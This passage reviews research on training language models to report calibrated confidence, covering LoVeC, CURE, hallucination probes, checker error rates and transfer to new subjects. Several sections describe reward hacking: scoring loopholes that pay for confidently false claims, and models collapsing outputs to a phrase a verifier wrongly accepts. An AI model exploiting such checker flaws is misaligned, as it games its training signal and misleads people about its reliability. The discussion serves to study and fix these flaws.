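In *LOVEC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained models to write a confidence from 0 to 10 after each sentence of a long answer. Their questions covered 7,919 people, places and other subjects taken from real conversations with chatbots, each with ten Google results as evidence. A judge model used the evidence to rate how factual each sentence was, also from 0 to 10. Zhang and colleagues divided both numbers by ten and based the reward on the logarithmic score, with the judge's rating in place of a right-or-wrong label.

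The label can be a fraction, so the best confidence for a partly true sentence is between 0 and 1, even if the model can identify exactly which part is wrong. If the judge gives the sentence about Hacker a 5, the best confidence is 0.5. A reader cannot tell from that number whether to doubt the award or the charities.

Zhang and colleagues trained one version of the model with GRPO, using this reward. They trained another with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of texts to make the model more likely to produce the preferred text and less likely to produce the other. Both texts in a pair contain the same sentences, but the preferred one has the judge's ratings as its confidence scores, while the other has random wrong scores.

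GPT-4o was the judge for DPO. On 312 sentences, its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the average of two human raters' scores, which had a correlation of 0.91 with each other. GPT-4o was too expensive to use throughout GRPO training, so the judge was a frozen copy of the model being trained. The copy had no more knowledge than that model, so the search results were the only outside check.

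The table shows results for Llama-3-8B on held-out questions from the same set. The Brier score and ECE measure confidence against the judge's fractional ratings, so they are not comparable with earlier figures. Rank correlation measures whether more factual sentences get higher confidence, and a score of 1 means the two rankings match exactly.

| Method | Brier score | ECE | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
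| LUQ (agreement among sampled answers) | 0.145 | 0.215 | 0.57 |
| Supervised training on the judge's ratings | 0.089 | 0.151 | 0.59 |
| LoVeC with GRPO | 0.060 | 0.082 | 0.63 |
| LoVeC with DPO | 0.063 | 0.054 | 0.62 |

LoVeC was also about 20 times faster than LUQ, which has to generate and compare several answers. The untrained model's ECE was only 0.06, but its rank correlation was 0.09, so its confidence scores were almost no help in identifying which sentences to trust.

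The GRPO reward has the loophole that Tan and colleagues described for the logarithmic score. Under the code in the paper's appendix, a plainly false sentence with a confidence of 0 earns 31.6 points, while a sentence that is equally likely to be entirely true or entirely false, with an honest confidence of 0.5, earns 27.7 on average. The code's bonus for factual sentences is at most 1.5 points, too little to close the gap.

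Zhang and colleagues saw no sign that their models exploited this loophole. The length and factual accuracy of the answers did not decline, and 100 sampled outputs per method showed no systematic repetition or copying. Training changed less than 1% of each model's parameters and penalized departures from its original behavior, which may have prevented the exploit.

### CURE: correcting the confidence in each claim

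In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) present CURE, a method in which the model reasons about a question and then lists separate claims, each with its own confidence. Software drops the claims below a threshold, 0.8 in their tests, and the model writes its answer from the rest. For example, if the charity claim about Hacker had a confidence of 0.5, it would be left out of the answer.

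After some preparatory training, CURE trains the model's stated confidence before its factual accuracy. In the confidence stage, VeriScore's pipeline labels each claim, and a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, rewrites the confidence scores and the reasons given for them. Supported claims get scores above 0.8, undecided ones about 0.5 and unsupported ones close to 0. The original and rewritten responses form a preference pair for DPO. Since both contain the same claims, the model can learn only from the difference in confidence.

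The second stage uses GRPO to reward accurate claims. A correct claim adds 0.4 to the reward and an incorrect one subtracts 0.6, so a claim with probability p of being correct adds p − 0.6 on average. Including a claim therefore increases the expected reward only if it is more than 60% likely to be correct. This applies the choice between answering and declining to each claim. Liu and Wang mask the words and numbers that express confidence, so this reward does not directly reinforce or discourage them.

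They also tried a single reward for both goals, which gave each claim

correctness + 1 − (correctness − confidence)² − 0.6

This led to almost uniformly high confidence, with about 95% of the numbers above 0.9. Liu and Wang give two reasons. Training made more of the claims correct, so a high number was right more often. GRPO also compares whole responses, which differ mainly in the claims they make, so the reward depends much more on the claims than on the confidence.

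The first reason explains high confidence but not overconfidence. If 84% of claims are correct and the model cannot tell which, the best confidence to state for each claim is still 0.84. The second reason explains why training might not reach that value. Lowering the confidence from 0.95 to 0.84 gains about 0.012 points per claim on average. Replacing one incorrect claim with a correct one, both at 0.95, gains 1.9 points, as much as correcting the confidence on more than 150 claims. RLCR has less of this problem because each response has only one answer to score.

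The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on FactBench, a set of questions that tend to produce false claims. The rebalanced version gives more weight to the rarer label.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before either stage | 78.1% | 0.157 | 0.200 | 0.605 |
| Joint reward | 83.9% | 0.154 | 0.192 | 0.620 |
| Joint reward, rebalanced | 83.9% | 0.143 | 0.188 | 0.621 |
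| CURE, confidence stage only | 82.5% | 0.159 | 0.214 | 0.648 |
| CURE, both stages | 84.4% | 0.136 | 0.195 | 0.667 |

Separate training was better at distinguishing correct claims from incorrect ones, but training with the rebalanced joint reward gave a better Brier score and nearly the same accuracy. The joint reward was also flawed because it gives 0.4 points to a claim that is certainly false and stated with zero confidence, so a model can raise its reward by adding false claims. The experiment therefore shows that this joint reward worked poorly, which is a weaker finding than Liu and Wang's conclusion that the two goals must be trained separately.

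The confidence stage improved AUROC but slightly worsened ECE and the Brier score. This may be because preference pairs are not a proper scoring rule. They push stated confidence above 0.8 for every supported claim and toward 0 for every unsupported one, and the best compromise between those two targets is not guaranteed to be the honest probability.

On biographies, CURE raised accuracy from 45.7% to 65.9%, but its ECE was 0.189, worse than the 0.124 for confidence computed from the untrained model's token probabilities. Liu and Wang attribute the untrained model's lower ECE to uniformly low confidence on a task where it is often wrong. That cannot be the whole explanation, because uniform confidence would give an AUROC of 0.5, and the untrained model's AUROC was 0.691, slightly higher than CURE's 0.676.

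The rewriting step can also train a model to state low confidence in correct claims. Liu and Wang give Llama-3.3-70B an example to follow in which a correct description of how a lithium-ion battery charges is marked incorrect. The sample rewrite lowers the stated confidence from 0.99 to 0.1 and adds a made-up reason, which is that the writer finds the directions of charging and discharging easy to confuse.

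### Probes that flag names, dates and citations

LoVeC and CURE both change what the model writes. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) instead trained probes that use the model's hidden states to estimate the probability that each token is part of a false detail. Confidence in the detail is 1 minus that probability. The probes run while the model is writing, so software could highlight a doubtful dose or stop the answer before the patient reads it.

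Each label has to apply to particular words, and splitting text into reworded claims obscures which words were wrong. Obeso and colleagues therefore labeled entities in the original text, such as people, dates, quantities and citations. They collected long answers to more than 20,000 prompts on subjects including medicine, law and history. Claude 4 Sonnet, with web search, picked out the entities and labeled each one "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". The last two count as hallucinated.

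Even a short false entity can contain correct words. In "born in 2002", only the last two digits may be false. Training therefore applies the label to every token in the entity at first, then gradually shifts to the token with the highest score. The target is then at least one high score in a false entity and low scores on every token in a true one.

The simplest version is a linear probe, which leaves the model unchanged. A stronger version adds LoRA adapters, small sets of trainable weights inside the model's layers. The adapters can change the model's answers, but for Llama-3.1-8B, a penalty for departing from the original model nearly eliminated these changes with little loss in detection performance.

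The table shows results for Llama-3.3-70B on LongFact, a set of prompts that call for detailed factual answers. Semantic entropy measures how much sampled answers disagree in meaning. Here, the samples are ten continuations that start just before each entity.

| Method | AUROC | Hallucinated entities caught when 10% of supported ones are flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 65% |
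| Probe with LoRA adapters | 0.90 | 72% |

The probes were clearly better, but they would still miss more than a quarter of the false details while flagging one true detail in ten. When a probe was used to make a model stop and decline to answer, the model gave meaningfully fewer false answers but also lost about half of its correct ones. Obeso and colleagues, who ran this test, do not consider the method ready for practical use.

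Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, used the same labels to train a small neural network with several layers. On LongFact answers from Qwen2.5-7B, they report an AUROC of 0.95 for this network and 0.90 for a linear probe. But at a 10% false alarm rate, the network caught only 70% of hallucinated entities, compared with 69% for the linear probe. Their table gives the same figures for accuracy as for AUROC, so one of the two columns is probably a mistake.

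### How accurate were the labels?

Obeso and colleagues audited Claude's labels in two ways. First, a person who had not seen the labels searched the web for 50 randomly chosen entities and agreed with Claude on 84% of them. With so few entities, the true agreement rate could easily be ten points higher or lower.

Second, they reworded passages from Wikipedia and inserted 904 errors, such as wrong dates and misattributed quotations. The pipeline caught 729 of them (80.6%). It correctly labeled every inserted error that it checked, so the errors it missed were all in text that it never selected for checking. It also wrongly flagged 15.8% of the entities in unaltered text.

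There can be many false flags when most entities are true. If 200 of 1,000 entities were false, these rates would produce about 161 correct flags and 126 false ones. Obeso and colleagues warn that facts from Wikipedia are probably easier to verify than what models write on their own, so labels on models' own writing may be less accurate.

The audit's findings apply to the test results as well as the training, because Claude also labeled the test answers. The AUROC of 0.90 measures how well a probe predicts Claude's verdicts, including the wrong ones. Semantic entropy was never trained on those verdicts, so part of its lower score may reflect a lack of fit to Claude's labeling habits.

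### Does the probe learn what is easy to find online?

A probe trained on these labels might learn to recognize well-documented facts instead of true ones. The labeling instructions tell Claude to be skeptical of obscure claims and to answer "Insufficient Information" if it cannot confirm them, and that answer counts as hallucinated. A true drug interaction described only in a journal that the search cannot open would get the same label as an invented one.

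Suppose 90% of a model's claims on each of two topics are true. A search confirms 95% of the true claims on the first topic but only 50% on the second, and it never confirms a false one. If unconfirmed claims count as false, the best-scoring confidence is about 0.86 for the first topic and 0.45 for the second. Training would therefore teach the model to state lower confidence on the second topic, even though it is equally accurate on both.

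Some effect of this kind is likely. The pipeline wrongly flagged 15.8% of unaltered details, even though they came from Wikipedia, one of the easiest sources to search. In Song and colleagues' sample, nearly all the unsupported claims were undecided rather than shown to be false.

However, obscurity is often a legitimate reason for a probe to give lower confidence. Min and colleagues found that the share of supported facts in ChatGPT's biographies fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. All of these people had Wikipedia pages, so a complete lack of sources cannot explain the drop, although thinner pages may explain some of it.

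Obeso and colleagues' probes also detected wrong solutions to math problems, where the labels came from the correct answers, so online coverage played no part. This is the strongest evidence that probes learn more than how well a claim is covered online. It shows that they pick up some general sign of error, but not that they give obscure true facts as much confidence as well-documented ones. Researchers could test that by having experts verify claims that a search leaves undecided, then comparing the probe's confidence in the true ones with its confidence in true claims that the search confirms.

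### Scoring a text by what its reader can predict

An earlier method avoids undecided claims by scoring the whole text by how it affects readers. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls a model calibrated if readers of its text can make calibrated forecasts about related questions.

Training starts with a question that has a known answer, such as which award Hacker won. Another model turns it into a broader request for a paragraph about the subject. The trained model writes the paragraph, and a stand-in for the reader uses it to assign probabilities to possible answers to the original question. The reward is the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. If the stand-in gives the correct award a probability of 0.6, the reward is −0.51. If the paragraph confidently names the wrong award and the stand-in gives the correct one a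 probability of only 0.05, the reward is −3.0.

The model first has to learn to express doubt in a paragraph. Band and colleagues sampled many paragraphs for each request and had another model combine them into a summary that stated more confidence in claims that appeared more often. They trained Llama 2 7B to imitate these summaries before starting reinforcement learning. In both human and automated tests, the resulting model was significantly better calibrated than versions trained for factual accuracy, and about as accurate.

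This approach also rewards useful expressions of doubt. A paragraph that names two possible awards and indicates which is more likely can earn a higher reward than one that omits the subject. CURE would drop both claims if their confidence was below the threshold. But the reward depends on the questions chosen for training. If no training question covers Hacker's charity work, the model can make any claim about it, with any confidence, without a direct penalty.

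## What happens when the checker makes mistakes

Training teaches a model to state the probability that the checker will mark its answer correct. If some of the checker's labels are wrong, that probability can be far from the probability that the answer is right. The model then states its confidence in the same way on questions that the checker never grades.

### The chance of approval

Let a be the checker's false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Let b be its false-negative rate, the share of right answers that it rejects. An answer with a chance p of being right can win approval in two ways. It can be right and escape a false rejection, with probability p(1 − b), or it can be wrong and slip through, with probability (1 − p)a. Together these give

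chance of approval = a + (1 − a − b)p

Under a proper scoring rule, the model gets the best expected score by stating the probability that the checker will mark its answer correct. Suppose the answer is correct with probability p, and the checker marks wrong answers correct at rate a and correct answers wrong at rate b. The model then learns to state a + (1 − a − b)p instead of p.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports error rates for two checkers on MATH500. A verifier model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. A rule-based checker, which uses fixed rules to compare the final answer with the answer key, accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones. The table shows the confidence a model would learn from each checker.

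| Real chance of being right | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from the verifier model | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Learned from the rule-based checker | 0 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.90 |

The verifier model makes stated confidence too high when the real chance of being right is below a/(a + b), about 0.67 here, and too low when it is above that. If the answer about the antibiotic has a 20% chance of being right, the patient sees a confidence of 44%. The rule-based checker only lowers confidence, by at most about ten points, which is the safer mistake for this patient.

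A test that uses the same checker as training cannot reveal the miscalibration caused by the checker's mistakes. Suppose 90% of a model's answers are right, but the checker accepts only 79% of them. If the model states a confidence of 0.79 for each answer, its measured expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, although its confidence is 11 percentage points too low. Obeso and colleagues' tests of their probes had this weakness.

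The learned confidence still ranks answers correctly as long as a + b is less than 1, because a higher chance of being right then means a higher chance of approval. However, random checker errors move the measured AUROC toward 0.5. If half the answers are right, the verifier model's errors would turn a real AUROC of 0.80 into about 0.66. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) describes AUROC as noisy but unbiased under random errors, which is true of how it orders competing methods but not of the figure itself. If the checker's errors are related to the confidence scores, the order can change too. In the paper's human evaluation of 450 outputs, part of this effect came from answer length, which influenced some checkers and some confidence methods.

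The formula assumes that the checker's errors are random among the right answers and among the wrong ones. If the model can recognize which answers the checker misjudges, it will learn a separate approval rate for them. For example, if a rule-based checker always rejects "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2", the model will learn to state low confidence in right answers that it writes as decimals. Such failures are common. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were equivalent to the key but written differently.

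### Why accuracy suffers less

Random checker errors do much less damage when training rewards only correctness. With the verifier model above, a right answer earns 0.838 on average and a wrong one 0.336. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which removes the 0.336 that both kinds of answer receive. The average gap between right and wrong answers is 0.502, or 1 − a − b, compared with 1 for a perfect checker, so training still favors right answers but with a weaker signal.

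Let r be the chance that the verifier model approves an answer, which depends partly on the model's false-positive rate. The average Brier penalty is lowest when the stated confidence q equals r, and subtracting a group average does not change this. Suppose two responses give the same answer, which has a 90% chance of being right, but one states a confidence of 0.90 and the other states 0.79. Under the verifier model's labels, the response that states 0.79 gets the lower average penalty.

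In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) worked out how a checker's random errors affect accuracy under GRPO. If a + b is below 1, the errors slow learning but don't change the final accuracy. At exactly 1 the model learns nothing, and above 1 training reinforces wrong answers. When they trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs, the switch from improving to getting worse came where they predicted.

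The claim about final accuracy has held up less well. Gupta and Joshi report that, with 1 − a − b at 0.3, that model's accuracy reached only 14.6% when false positives dominated and 16.0% when false negatives did, compared with 20.8% under a clean checker. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested two smaller Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics and found that the gap persisted even with much more computing power.

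Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) are more optimistic in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3-8B on short Python problems and, in randomly chosen groups of responses, recorded every passed test as failed and every failed test as passed. When they did this to up to 20% of groups, the score on held-out problems stayed within 1 point of the score after clean training. The 95% interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the real loss could be larger. At 30%, the score was 2 points lower than after clean training. Training can tolerate these errors because swapping the results reverses the training step only for the affected groups, so at 20%, four groups in five still move the model in the right direction.

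Training confidence on those labels would work much worse. With a and b both at 0.2, the model would learn to state 0.74 when the real probability is 0.90, and 0.32 when it is 0.20. Further training only brings the model closer to these wrong values. A checker can therefore be accurate enough for training a model to write programs but not for training it to estimate how often they work.

The swaps were also less disruptive than many real errors because Plesner and colleagues redrew them each time they gave the model a problem, so the checker did not keep making the same errors. Reversing the test results of 10% of individual responses lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864. When verifier models judged the programs instead, the best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter verifier and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one, in one run each.

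Faulty answer keys can also distort a model's confidence much more than its accuracy. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced some keys with the model's own most common wrong answer. In most settings, test accuracy stayed close to normal with up to 30% of the keys replaced. But suppose a model is right 90% of the time and cannot tell which keys are wrong. The checker would approve at most 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 66%, of its answers, so its confidence would settle at 0.66 or lower.

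Even the accuracy result is in dispute. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that earlier work found training robust to wrong answers mainly because the supposedly wrong data included correct ones. Gupta and Joshi summarize the paper as finding that mathematics accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the answer keys were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

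### Experiments with faulty labels

The formula for learned confidence follows from the scoring rule. *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels* (2021) proves a related result for classifiers whose training labels flip at random. These classifiers learn a mixture of the true probabilities and a uniform guess, so the probabilities they learn are not calibrated to the correct labels.

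Hanada and Futami (2026) ran the closest experimental test in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*. They simulated two to four error-prone annotators and adjusted the probabilities of ordinary tabular-data classifiers to fit the annotators' average label. On ACSIncome, a set of US survey records, one standard adjustment raised the expected calibration error (ECE) against the true labels from 0.066 to 0.123. When they corrected for the annotators' estimated error rates, the same adjustment lowered the ECE to 0.024.

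Another experiment used real errors made by people sorting photographs into categories. Adjusting an image model's probabilities to these people's labels cut the expected calibration error (ECE) measured against those labels from 0.028 to 0.005, but increased it when measured against the reference labels. The formula predicts this, since fitting the probabilities more closely to people's labels can make them less accurate.

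These experiments adjusted the output of already trained classifiers. Researchers could test language models directly by training one model several times on the same answers, with a known share of the labels flipped each time, and comparing its stated confidence with the formula's prediction.

### Correcting the bias

A developer who knows a and b can solve the formula for p:

p = (chance of approval − a) ÷ (1 − a − b)

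For the verifier model, this correction turns a learned 0.79 back into 0.90. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a model's overall accuracy. The correction comes from a 1978 method for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It can also correct a measured ECE. Wrong labels affect the accuracy of each group of answers but not its average confidence, so only the accuracy needs correcting (*Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, 2026).

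Loss correction builds the same repair into training. The developer replaces each label with

corrected label = (label − a) ÷ (1 − a − b)

For the verifier model, the corrected label is 1.32 for an approval and −0.67 for a rejection. Neither is a possible probability, but because the verifier approves 83.8% of right answers and 33.6% of wrong ones, the corrected labels average 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. The Brier score computed with these labels is therefore lowest, on average, at q = p.

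Correcting the labels adds noise. For an answer with an even chance of being right, the corrected label has nearly four times the variance of a true label, so training needs nearly four times as many answers for the same precision. With the logarithmic score, a corrected label outside the range from 0 to 1 can also let the loss fall without limit. Hanada and Futami keep the probabilities away from 0 and 1 to prevent this. Their corrected adjustments lowered the true ECE in 11 of 12 comparisons.

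Researchers have applied similar corrections to accuracy training. *Noise-corrected GRPO* estimates how often the checker's errors flip the reward, then removes the resulting bias from the updates. Gupta and Joshi report gains of up to 6.7 points in mathematics. But they describe a different correction that failed when the wrong answer keys followed the model's own errors, even though it used the true error rates.

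### When the error rates are unknown or vary

Dividing by 1 − a − b magnifies any mistake in the rates. Suppose the verifier model accepts 40% of wrong answers about drugs, but the developer corrects using the 33.6% rate measured on mathematics. An answer with a 20% chance of being right would then get a corrected estimate of 30%.

The checker's verdicts alone are not enough to determine its error rates. If it accepts 60% of the answers, most of the answers may be right, or the checker may be accepting many wrong ones. Hanada and Futami show that the error rates can be worked out from the patterns of agreement among three or more checkers, but only if the checkers err independently of one another, both on correct answers and on incorrect ones.

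Error rates also change with difficulty. In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 15 models judged one another's answers without an answer key, and they wrongly rejected more right answers as the problems became harder. Gupta and Joshi put the rate of these wrong rejections at 0.6% in the easiest quarter of problems and 49% in the hardest. Verifier models tend to work out their own solution and compare it with the answer, and on hard problems that solution is often wrong. A correction that uses one average rate would therefore raise confidence too much on easy questions and too little on hard ones.

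The checker's error rates can also depend on which model wrote the answers. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) used Gemma 4 31B to grade biology answers from two models. The value of 1 − a − b was 0.53 for answers from Qwen2.5-7B but only 0.18 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen2.5, but correcting both scores with the same error rates put it 21.8 points behind, with a 95% interval that excluded the true difference.

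Stronger models can make mistakes that are harder to catch. Zhou and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-72B checked math answers, it rejected 68% of the wrong ones from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. The weaker models often contradicted themselves, while the stronger ones built coherent arguments on an early error.

Suppose the verifier rejects 5% of right answers from either model. For an answer with a 20% chance of being right, the weaker model would learn to state a confidence of 0.45 and the stronger model 0.85. All of the stronger model's confidence levels would fall between 0.83 and 0.95. These verifiers had no answer key, and the comparison is between different models. Gupta and Joshi hypothesize that checkers with a key lose accuracy in the same way when a single model improves during training.

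### Errors that the model can learn to trigger

Some false positives come from a pattern in the answer, such as a stock phrase that a verifier model tends to approve. If the policy sometimes writes the phrase and earns a reward for it, training makes the phrase more common. The false-positive rate measured before training is then a poor estimate of the rate at the end.

Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a model can exploit an error matters more than how often the error initially occurs. In one study they cover, 94% of a model's outputs shrank to a single phrase that the verifier accepted. In another, on arithmetic, accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6% when the model learned a pattern that the verifier always approved, but the model did not adopt a pattern that was approved only half the time.

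A calibration reward doesn't protect against a faulty checker. RLCR's average reward at the best confidence is r², where r is the chance that the checker approves the answer. Under the verifier model's MATH500 error rates, an honest attempt with a 60% chance of being right has a 64% chance of approval and an average reward of 0.41. A meaningless answer that the checker approves 95% of the time gets an average reward of 0.90, and the model learns to state 95% confidence in it. A separate confidence head trained on the same labels would also learn 95%.

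Many false positives never spread like this. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined unit tests that miss some bugs and found that the share of wrongly accepted programs did not grow in any of three model families. Even so, close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, mostly on tasks that an inspection could have identified beforehand. A model could learn to be overconfident on those tasks while its average confidence looked reasonable.

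### Audits, extra checkers and probabilities

The most direct remedy is to have people check a sample of the labels. In one example from Lee and colleagues, where a is 0.3 and b is 0.1, checking about 200 answers narrows the 95% interval for accuracy to less than 0.1. This is a favorable case, because the corrected accuracy is zero and the interval cannot extend below that. With the verifier model's MATH500 rates and an accuracy of 50%, their variance formula gives a margin of about 12 points either way for 200 checked answers. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 1,100 checked answers.

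Fiedler's results suggest auditing each model and subject separately, which multiplies the work. He favors a method called PPI++, which starts from the accuracy of the audited answers and gives the checker's verdicts less weight the worse the checker is. In the biology test, it correctly put Gemma 3 ahead, but by 13.7 points instead of 4.8. For confidence, a developer can also avoid estimating a and b by fitting a curve from the model's stated confidence directly to the audited labels. This requires the audited answers to resemble the ones users will see.

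Adding more checkers helps only a little. If three verifier models had the MATH500 error rates and made independent errors, a majority vote would accept 26% of wrong answers and reject 7% of right ones. A true accuracy of 0.20 would then be measured as 0.40. Averaging the three verdicts would give 0.44, the same as a single verifier, because each verdict has the same bias. Real checkers also share many of their mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judge models together provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

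Another common design sends answers that a rule-based checker rejects to a verifier model. This recovers correct answers in unusual formats, and Gupta and Joshi report accuracy gains of 2.3 to 2.8 points from such designs. But if the verifier model accepts wrong answers as often as it did on MATH500, the combined false-positive rate rises from 0 to about 34%. The rule-based checker alone would be better for training confidence.

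Training can also skip doubtful verdicts. *Audit-First VAPO* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the checker's confidence and other signals to decide whether to apply an update, skip it or ask a second verifier. The method sets this rule using audited labels, to keep harmful updates below a chosen share of those applied. This limit held in 57 of 60 runs with various kinds of checker error. In a test on GSM8K with a limit of 8%, the method applied 41% of the proposed updates, and 7% of those were harmful.

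However, skipping answers on which verifiers disagree makes the model overconfident. Gupta and Joshi report that most of these answers are wrong. The remaining answers therefore look too accurate, much as Song and colleagues' claims did when the undecided ones were left out.

Training can replace the 0 or 1 with a verifier model's probability that the answer is right. If these probabilities are accurate, training moves the stated confidence toward the correct target, and the labels are less noisy. Gupta and Joshi describe some support for keeping the verifier's uncertainty in the training signal. Weighting the votes among a model's own answers by a verifier's imprecise verdicts improved accuracy in all 15 comparisons with a plain majority vote, while using the verdicts to discard answers did harm.

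The verifier's probabilities need calibrating too. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) combines the outputs of several judge models into one probability and calibrates it on a small labeled set. Good calibration on average is not enough for training a model's stated confidence. Suppose the verifier gives 0.7 to answers about both drug interactions and doses, but 90% of the interaction answers are right and only 50% of the dose answers are. With equal numbers of each, its 0.7 is perfectly calibrated overall, but a model trained on it will state 70% for both.

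## Does the confidence hold in other subjects?

Most confidence training uses mathematics and trivia questions because developers can easily collect checked answers to them. A patient who asks about taking an antibiotic with a blood thinner may therefore be relying on confidence that was never checked on medical questions. In tests on new subjects, a model's confidence usually still ranks right answers above wrong ones better than chance, but the stated numbers are often far from its actual accuracy.

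### Why ranking can survive when calibration fails

Suppose a developer trains a confidence head on a subject where the model gets 700 of 1,000 answers right. Some sign of reliability, such as a steady line of reasoning, appears in 420 of the right answers and 105 of the wrong ones. Of these 525 answers, 80% are right, so the head learns to give them a confidence of 0.80. Of the other 475 answers, 280 are right, so the head gives them 0.59 and is perfectly calibrated on this subject.

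Now suppose the model answers 1,000 questions on a subject where it gets only 200 right. The sign still appears in 60% of right answers (120) and 35% of wrong ones (280). The head still gives these 400 answers a confidence of 0.80, but only 30% of them are right. It gives the other 600 a confidence of 0.59, but only 13% of them are right. Its ECE rises from 0 to 0.47.

The AUROC is 0.625 on both subjects because it depends only on how the head's scores are distributed among right answers and among wrong ones, and both distributions are the same in the two subjects.

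The corrected figure follows from the odds, which are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

corrected odds = stated odds × (overall odds in the new subject ÷ overall odds in the old one)

A confidence of 0.80 means odds of 4. The overall odds of a correct answer fall from 70/30, or 2.33, to 20/80, or 0.25. The corrected odds are therefore 4 × 0.25 ÷ 2.33 = 0.43, or a probability of 0.30. By the same formula, a stated 0.95 should be 0.67 and a stated 0.50 should be about 0.10. The correction lowers every confidence but keeps the answers in the same order. On an easier subject, the stated confidences are too low.

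The cues the head relies on can also stop predicting accuracy in a new subject. When RLCR trained on HotpotQA, for example, a missing paragraph was a strong sign that the answer would be wrong. Trivia questions come with no paragraphs, so the same cue is useless or misleading there. When cues fail in this way, the ranking of answers by confidence also gets worse, and no single adjustment of the numbers can repair it.

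A lower AUROC on a new subject does not prove that cues have failed, because answers to some sets of questions are harder to rank than others. When Damani and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR on HotpotQA, its AUROC was 0.58 there and averaged 0.71 on six other sets. The version trained on correctness alone also scored higher on the other sets, with 0.62 compared with 0.53 on HotpotQA. Comparing methods on the same new questions is therefore safer than comparing one method's AUROC between the old and new subjects.

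### Results on new subjects

The table gives results for several of the methods described so far. In each pair, the first figure comes from a test in the training subject and the second from the new test. SimpleQA has questions about obscure facts. GPQA, CommonsenseQA and MedQA are multiple-choice tests. GPQA has science questions written by experts, CommonsenseQA has questions about everyday knowledge, and MedQA has questions from medical exams. Questions in QAMPARI have several right answers.

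| Method and model | Move | Other changes | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR, Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA to TriviaQA | No paragraphs | 62% → 61% | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.69 → 0.73 |
| RLCR, Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA to SimpleQA | No paragraphs, much harder | 62% → 12% | 0.03 → 0.34 | 0.69 → 0.60 |
| RLCR, Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA to CommonsenseQA | Multiple choice, much easier | 62% → 91% | 0.03 → 0.30 | 0.69 → 0.73 |
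| CALIBER, 7B | Mathematics to TriviaQA | Harder | 78% → 63% | 0.03 → 0.08 | 0.81 → 0.81 |
| CALIBER, 7B | Mathematics to SimpleQA | Much harder | 78% → 5% | 0.03 → 0.30 | 0.81 → 0.67 |
| CALIBER, 30B | Mathematics to GPQA | Multiple choice, harder | 82% → 58% | 0.02 → 0.03 | 0.80 → 0.73 |
| CoCal head (group targets), Qwen3-8B | Mathematics to five factual sets | Much harder | 64% → 31% | 0.10 → 0.10 | 0.88 → 0.73 |
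| RLCR, Qwen3-8B | Mathematics to five factual sets | Harder | 54% → 31% | 0.11 → 0.35 | 0.86 → 0.67 |
| DCPO, Qwen3-8B | Mathematics to five factual sets | Harder | 59% → 32% | 0.14 → 0.48 | 0.83 → 0.62 |
| Written number, Qwen3-4B | Mathematics to SimpleQA | Much harder | 40% → 6% | 0.18 → 0.46 (smoothed) | 0.90 → 0.70 |
| PPO critic, Qwen3-4B | Mathematics to SimpleQA | Much harder | 39% → 3% | 0.06 → 0.67 (smoothed) | 0.88 → 0.73 |
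| Rewarding Doubt, Llama-3-8B | TriviaQA to MedQA | Multiple choice, harder | 63% → 52% | 0.02 → 0.11 | 0.86 → 0.66 |
| Rewarding Doubt, Llama-3-8B | TriviaQA to CommonsenseQA | Multiple choice, easier | 63% → 72% | 0.02 → 0.29 | 0.86 → 0.64 |
| Rewarding Doubt, Llama-3-8B | TriviaQA to QAMPARI | Several answers, much harder | 63% → about 25% | 0.02 → 0.18 | 0.86 → 0.66 |

Every AUROC in the table stays above 0.5 in the new subject. ECE rises in nearly every row, and it tends to rise most where accuracy changes most. When accuracy stayed about the same, as when RLCR moved from HotpotQA to TriviaQA, calibration was nearly as good as before.

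Even when confidence training transfers poorly to another subject, it is usually better than no training. Bani-Harouni and colleagues found that training reduced ECE from 0.45 to 0.11 and raised AUROC from 0.51 to 0.66 on MedQA, the closest of these tests to the patient's question. The trained model still gives a wrong medical answer higher confidence than a right one about a third of the time.

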